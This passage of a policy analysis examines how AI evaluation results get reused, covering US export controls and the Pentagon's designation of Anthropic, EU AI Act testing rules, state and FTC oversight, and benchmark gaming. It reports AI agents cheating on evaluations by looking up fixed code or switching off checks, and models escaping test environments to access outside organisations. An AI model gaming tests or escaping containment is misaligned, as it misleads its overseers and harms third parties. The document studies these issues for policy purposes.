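The order also received less scrutiny than an ordinary licence decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not require their approval. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place. A reviewer from another department might have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing, which Anthropic checked only after the order was issued. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of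 funding more enforcement.

Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would make it harder for officials to overreact to a minor finding, or for a company to dismiss a serious one. However, the scale would also apply to the products of the companies drafting it.

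### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
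- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing. It will also show them its threat reports before publication and take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

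Anthropic said the commitments partly reflected nearly two years of existing cooperation and did not describe them as a condition for lifting the controls. But it was in a weak bargaining position while both models were unavailable to most customers.

None of the published commitments limits what officials may do with the information. If Anthropic reports a serious bypass under the second commitment, Commerce could use the report to justify another export order. The company might therefore hesitate to report a doubtful case. The aviation rules avoid this problem by barring regulators from using most reports against the pilots who file them.

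Export controls also pressure developers that have not received a letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Executive Order 14409, which is supposed to be voluntary. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was limiting a new release to a small group of trusted partners.

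This use of export controls fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well. Commerce had used "is informed" letters to stop particular sales to suspicious buyers, and it now used one to control who could use an online service anywhere in the world. In a private letter, officials presented this as an ordinary licence requirement and did not acknowledge that it was a new kind of control. But people noticed the change, because Anthropic announced the order the same day and lawyers were soon debating it in public.

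Commerce may also have had a lawful power and used it clumsily. Whether it had that power depends mainly on how broadly a court would read "release" and "technology". If Congress gave BIS explicit power over remote access, most of the legal doubt would disappear, but officials could still base an order on a finding that nobody outside the government had checked.

### Two military uses that Anthropic would not allow

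The Pentagon dispute began with contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for Defense Department work allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

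These terms barred certain uses, but Anthropic could enforce them only through the contract, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter a model already on the department's systems. The department accepted this arrangement for a time. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

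That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans from surveillance data.

The department did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the designation, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). The institute argues that when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure the system will be available when they need it. The government's lawyer later told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting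 in court arguments* (2026).

Officials also cited a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. It was the first American company to receive the designation,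 according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### Two laws with different wording

Congress drafted the first of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. Lawmakers were thinking of cases such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

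The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a broader power to exclude suppliers from federal contracts. Before 2026 there was only one publicly reported use of either law, according to Lawfare. In September 2025 the director of national intelligence used the 2018 act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order applied only to contracts with intelligence agencies.

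| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Also "manipulate" a product |
| Contracts affected | Those for certain sensitive Defense Department systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Ruling on Anthropic | California court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Appeals court upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

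### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on particular terms or asking awkward questions. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a later version of Claude. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government's records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such sabotage.

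Officials had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. The department had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any. The department's regulations required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

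Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that this order had no legal basis.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the designation. They held that "any person" can include a well-meaning supplier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals could deny the department a function it needs.

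Anthropic had pointed out that it could not switch off a model already on the department's systems. The majority replied that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had given less weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

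Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts disagreed mainly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The courts disagreed less about the laws' wording than their results suggest, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

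Neither ruling is likely to be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the other case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force in the meantime.

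### When a lawful use is still a new one

Even if the appeals court is right that the Defense Department used a broad power lawfully, this could still be function creep, because a system's proper purpose can be narrower than what the law allows. The department used a power meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems against a supplier that openly refused a contract term. Hegseth announced the designation on social media, but the department presented it as an ordinary finding of supply-chain risk.

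The best defence of the designation is that an army needs to know its tools will work. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers. But contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military, and the appeals majority accepted that checking every such use would have been slow and uncertain. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors.

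The government's conduct makes the security concern harder to believe. After the designation, several agencies worked with Anthropic on using its Mythos model for cyber defence. The California ruling also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

Insisting on a contract term that bars certain uses may therefore be risky for a company. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

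A developer might agree to give government testers a model without safeguards, on condition that nobody uses it for espionage. Neither ruling dealt with this kind of agreement, and the 2018 act may not cover a test copy that the government has not bought. But if the developer also sells models to the Defense Department, it may hesitate to insist on the condition, because officials who object could threaten its much larger military business.

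## Laws on what evaluation findings may be used for

Legislation gives limited help to a developer that cannot safely insist on contract terms controlling what officials do with its test results. The EU and several American states have passed laws on frontier models, and Congress is considering others. These laws mostly control who may see a developer's information, and do much less to control what officials may use it for.

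Confidentiality does not prevent new uses of a test result, since a regulator can keep the result from the public and still base a fine on it. US aviation and cyber law also restrict how regulators may use a report against whoever filed it. The nearest equivalent in the EU's AI Act protects companies that test products under official supervision, but it does not cover official tests of frontier models.

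### When the EU may test a model

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants, and the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Office can start by requesting the records that developers must keep and any other information necessary to assess whether they are complying.

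*Article 92* lets the Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives, on either of two grounds:

- to check whether the developer is complying with the act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks to the EU, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel.

The first ground allows testing only when documents are not enough. The second is broader because officials can test without first suspecting a breach or asking for documents.

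Under both articles, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose when it makes a request, and it must also give reasons when it requests access to a model. Suppose it requests access to check whether a developer has properly assessed the risk of biological weapons. If the testers then measure how well the model writes advertisements, the developer can object that this falls outside the stated purpose. But neither article expressly forbids the Commission from later using the results for another purpose.

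The Commission can fine a developer on the basis of an evaluation. Checking compliance is one of the two purposes that lawmakers gave these tests from the start, so this is not function creep. But a developer that helps the AI Office with a test is also helping an authority that can punish it, an arrangement that American pilots distrusted in 1975.

### What officials may pass on

The main rules on sharing are in Article 78, which requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

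The article also leaves several routes open. Together with the Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, it gives roughly this picture:

| Use of an evaluation finding | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Fining the developer for breaking the act | Allowed |
| Keeping a model off the market | Allowed as an urgent measure, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
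| Warning authorities in member states | Allowed |
| Criminal investigations in a member state | Existing duties to provide information under criminal law still apply |
| Sharing with a regulator outside the EU | Allowed where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement is in place |
| Publishing trade secrets | Generally forbidden |
| Unrelated cases, such as a merger review | Neither expressly allowed nor expressly forbidden |

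The last row matters because the Commission also reviews large mergers. If the AI Office found that a developer's unreleased model was far ahead of its rivals, the officials reviewing that developer's merger might want to know. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the finding would not have to leave the institution to reach them.

The rules on necessity and deletion count against such a use, and a court might infer from them that officials may use the data only for its original purpose. But a deletion rule mainly limits how long officials keep data. It also refers to data they have "collected", which may not include a report the Office wrote about its own test.

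A foreign regulator that receives a finding could also put it to a new use. If the Commission told an American agency that a model was unusually good at hacking, the agency would have to keep the finding confidential, but Article 78 does not require the confidentiality arrangement to limit how the agency uses it. A developer might reasonably worry about that after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic.

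### A limit that covers chatbots but not models

In June 2026 the EU agreed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). It adds Article 75a, which provides that information collected under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", a restriction that Articles 91 and 92 lack.

That clause applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built by the company that made the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The amendments did not change Articles 78, 91 or 92.

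If the Office inspects a company's chatbot and copies its safety records, it may use them only for the purpose of the AI Act, which probably rules out giving them to merger officials. If the Office instead requests similar records about the underlying model under Article 91, the new clause does not apply. The drafters may not have intended this difference. They may simply have wanted a limit to accompany the Office's powers under Article 75a to enter premises, copy records and seal rooms.

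The limit is fairly loose even for chatbots. "The purpose of this Regulation" includes enforcement, so a company's answers can still lead to a fine. The Office must also share with the relevant national authorities what its outside experts and auditors find when monitoring these systems.

The same package openly allows another secondary use. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain information from the authorities that supervise AI systems if they need it to do their job. For example, an equality body could ask for the test results of a hiring tool that seemed to mark women down. Like Obermeyer's study of the medical algorithm, this secondary use would be beneficial.

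### Deep access without the developer's logs

The July rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow testers deep access, including to a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and possibly more, but the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

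The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them, which would make the next test a poor measure of the model's capabilities.

But the developer's log may be the only independent record of how the testers used the model, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log. If a tester used the model to write attack code for someone else, that might be impossible to prove afterwards. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly requires access logs.

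The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must check their links to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The experts must follow Article 78's rules on confidentiality, necessity and deletion. The developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert does not meet the criteria.

These checks focus on commercial ties. Experts must declare their interests, but the regulation does not specifically require them to be independent of national governments. UNSCOM's experience with borrowed inspectors suggests that this gap could matter.

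When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the act, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the case file, which may hold other companies' secrets. The regulation allows them to use those documents only for that case and for related proceedings under the act. It has no matching rule for the Commission.

### Protection from fines in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, usually before putting it on the market, following a plan the two have agreed in advance. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act if the company keeps to the plan and its terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If regulators responsible for other laws actively took part and gave guidance, the company is also protected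 from fines under those laws.

Suppose a company tests a hiring tool in a sandbox and finds that it ranks older applicants too low. If the company has followed the rules, it can show the result to the authority without risking a fine. This gives it a reason to look for problems, much as pilots have a reason to report mistakes to NASA.

The protection is narrower than a bar on using the finding because it covers only fines. The authority can still act on the finding in other ways, such as telling the company to fix the tool, and an applicant who suffered harm may be able to sue.

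It also does little for frontier models, because sandboxes are for AI systems and compulsory evaluations under Article 92 take place outside them. The June amendments allow the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. They left the protection from fines unchanged and gave member states until August 2027 to have their own sandboxes running.

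### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel, through which it can learn about problems that a company has not reported.

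More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not start one.

The most serious questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the Hugging Face break-in and a similar case that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

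It is disputed whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission could reply that a company's ability to contain its models affects the safety of those it sells in Europe. If the lawyers are right, however, the Commission would be using its powers on an activity that lawmakers chose to exempt.

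*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

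By early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation yet, so nobody has tested the limits on how it may use the results.

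### State laws that keep reports from the public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The law exempts both the reports and the summaries from public records requests.

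SB 53 lets the emergency office or the state attorney general pass the incident reports to the legislature, the governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not limit what the recipients may do with the reports.

If a developer tells California that a model helped someone attack a water company, the state could send the report to a federal regulator, which could use it to open its own investigation. SB 53 gives internal risk assessments more protection. It does not list them among the documents officials may pass on, and it limits access within the emergency office to staff who need to know.

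Two more state laws will add to the records that developers produce. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits may improve safety, but they will also produce detailed accounts of developers' weaknesses that other agencies may want to see.

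### Proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The bill gives the programme purposes well beyond deciding whether a particular model is safe. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of federal oversight and to develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. A developer's test results could therefore be used to support nationalising it. But these purposes are written into the bill, so Congress would vote on them before any testing began.

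The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Another bill, the Great American AI Act, has a sunset clause for the government's existing testing centre. As with Section 702, such a clause could give critics some leverage over how officials use the results.

Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

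### The Federal Trade Commission asks for safety records

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

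The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new AI law. It can ask the companies for their own copies and, as in the Comair case, restricting what the government may do with its copy would not prevent that.

There is a good case that this is proper enforcement. Suppose a developer tells customers that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with cyberattacks, but the safeguards fail one time in five in its own tests. Those tests may be the best evidence that the company misled people. If the FTC could not use them, a company could advertise its safety while shielding the evidence against that claim. The FTC was also checking companies' claims long before frontier AI existed, so this use of safety records is probably not function creep on the agency's part.

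The objection is that the companies produced many of these records to find and fix problems. If a frank test report can later be used as evidence against its author, managers may order fewer tests, and staff may describe failures vaguely or discuss them only by phone. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. A smaller developer that sees this might decide to record less to protect itself.

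There is no public evidence yet that developers are writing less down. The AI Act and the state laws limit how much developers could leave unrecorded, since these laws require certain records and reports, and the EU can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers. These duties work best for documents that a regulator knows should exist, and are much less likely to get a developer to run an optional test or an engineer to write a blunt email warning that a safeguard does not work.

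## Measurements reused as training targets, sales claims and legal triggers

Once a tester publishes a test result, limits on who may see or use it stop working. The test's designers may have wanted only to track progress, but a developer can train its next model to score higher, and a legislature can write the score into a law. These new uses can also lead people to compete over the score, which may then stop measuring what the designers intended.

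### How a score stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Function creep in AI usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. At first the scores track ability fairly well, because little depends on them. Then investors start asking about the scores, or customers start using them to choose models. Developers respond by training on similar tasks and releasing whichever version scores best. This isn't necessarily dishonest, and some of it improves the model. But developers put less work into abilities the benchmark leaves out, so the score rises faster than general ability.

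Leaked answers can raise a model's score without improving its ability. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 coding tasks. Solutions to 30 of the tasks are then posted online, and the developer's next model memorises them in training. The new model is no better at coding, so it still solves 40% of the 70 tasks it has not seen, but with the 30 memorised answers its score rises to 58.

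| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 leaked tasks | 12 solved | 30 solved |
| 70 other tasks | 28 solved | 28 solved |
| Published score | 40 | 58 |
| Score on 100 fresh tasks | 40 | 40 |

If a law imposed extra duties on models scoring above 50, it would cover the new model but not the old one, even though they are equally capable.

A law that restricts models scoring above a certain level on a hacking test would give developers a reason to want low scores, even though they want high scores when selling a model to security firms. The same test can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability, depending on what people use it for.

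### Leaked answers and cheating agents

MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, went through most of this cycle. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A model that scored 99% would almost certainly have memorised the answer key, including its mistakes.

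AI agents have more ways to cheat because they can run code and often browse the internet. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) describes two kinds of cheating found in a search of past test records at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. For example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs in real software, and some agents looked up a later version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. In "grader gaming", the agent exploits the scoring system. Some agents switched off the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

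The highest rate of cheating was 4.8% of runs, on a CAISI test that asks agents to exploit a particular flaw in a server. In those runs, the agent succeeded by crashing the server, which doesn't show that it can break into one. The rates on the two other benchmarks were 0.3% or less. These are lower bounds, since CAISI could count only the cheating it found. Even 4.8% could change the order of two closely matched models.

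Researchers at UC Berkeley found much more room for cheating. According to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, they got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The findings are compatible, since the Berkeley team was trying to break the benchmarks and CAISI looked at what models did in ordinary testing. But the gap between them suggests that cheating could become much more common as agents get better at finding loopholes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had already gone well beyond looking up an answer online.

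### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. Its "time horizon" expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rewritten as:

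probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for four hours, though people often read it that way. It also explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs are messier. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its creators at METR (2026) adds that horizons for visual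 computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Tenfold increases in the horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to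 5 hours.

### How others have used the time horizon

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite METR's chart as evidence that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. The article also describes chief executives radically changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart does not measure job losses or the risk of an AI takeover.

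According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the time horizon was also an input to AI 2027, a forecast that has reached millions of people, including the US vice president. Such forecasts depend heavily on how people extend the trend. METR points out in its note that changing one assumption about future growth in the AI Futures Project's timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

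*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam treats this gap as a failure of the charts, but it is better evidence against using METR's chart to predict performance at work, a use METR had already warned about, than against METR's measurements of its own tasks.

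Some reuse has been careful. Anthropic compared METR's figure of nearly five hours with data on how people use Anthropic's coding tool, where even very long uninterrupted stretches of work lasted about 42 minutes. The company warned, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, that the two numbers are not directly comparable because METR measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs.

The overall pace of AI progress is a related measurement that now has formal consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently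 meet" the threshold. Its amended filing of 10 November said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. A company in this position has mixed incentives, because fast progress may impress investors but also raises questions about safety.

It would also have been fairly easy to train for the time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could have built practice exercises on those topics. The post gives no evidence that anyone did so deliberately, but METR's note describes a more general problem, which is that any test with automatic marking resembles a training exercise, because developers train models by rewarding correct answers on tasks that a computer can mark.

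### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers tracked it because models trained with more compute were generally more capable. It appealed to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk.

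The higher figure may well exclude several of the most capable models, which the law is meant to cover. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. The legal count may differ from McCandlish's because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning.

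The main reason is better software, which the research group Epoch AI explains now lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. It would be just as dangerous, but well below California's threshold.

Goodhart's law explains only part of this. Developers have a commercial reason to save compute regardless of the law, though a threshold may give some a further reason to stay just below it. Lawmakers adopted the measure openly, so its use in law is hard to call function creep in Koops's sense. Their mistake was to fix a number whose relationship to capability was changing. The EU can adjust its threshold without passing a new act, and can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. Lowering the threshold without other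 changes would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many older and weaker ones.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

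Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the figures are natural logarithms.

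Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. To support the proposal, OpenAI published results for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

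Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to relying on it as a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward it for solving problems.

Kaplan's figures support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad capability index, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity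 limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that time.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

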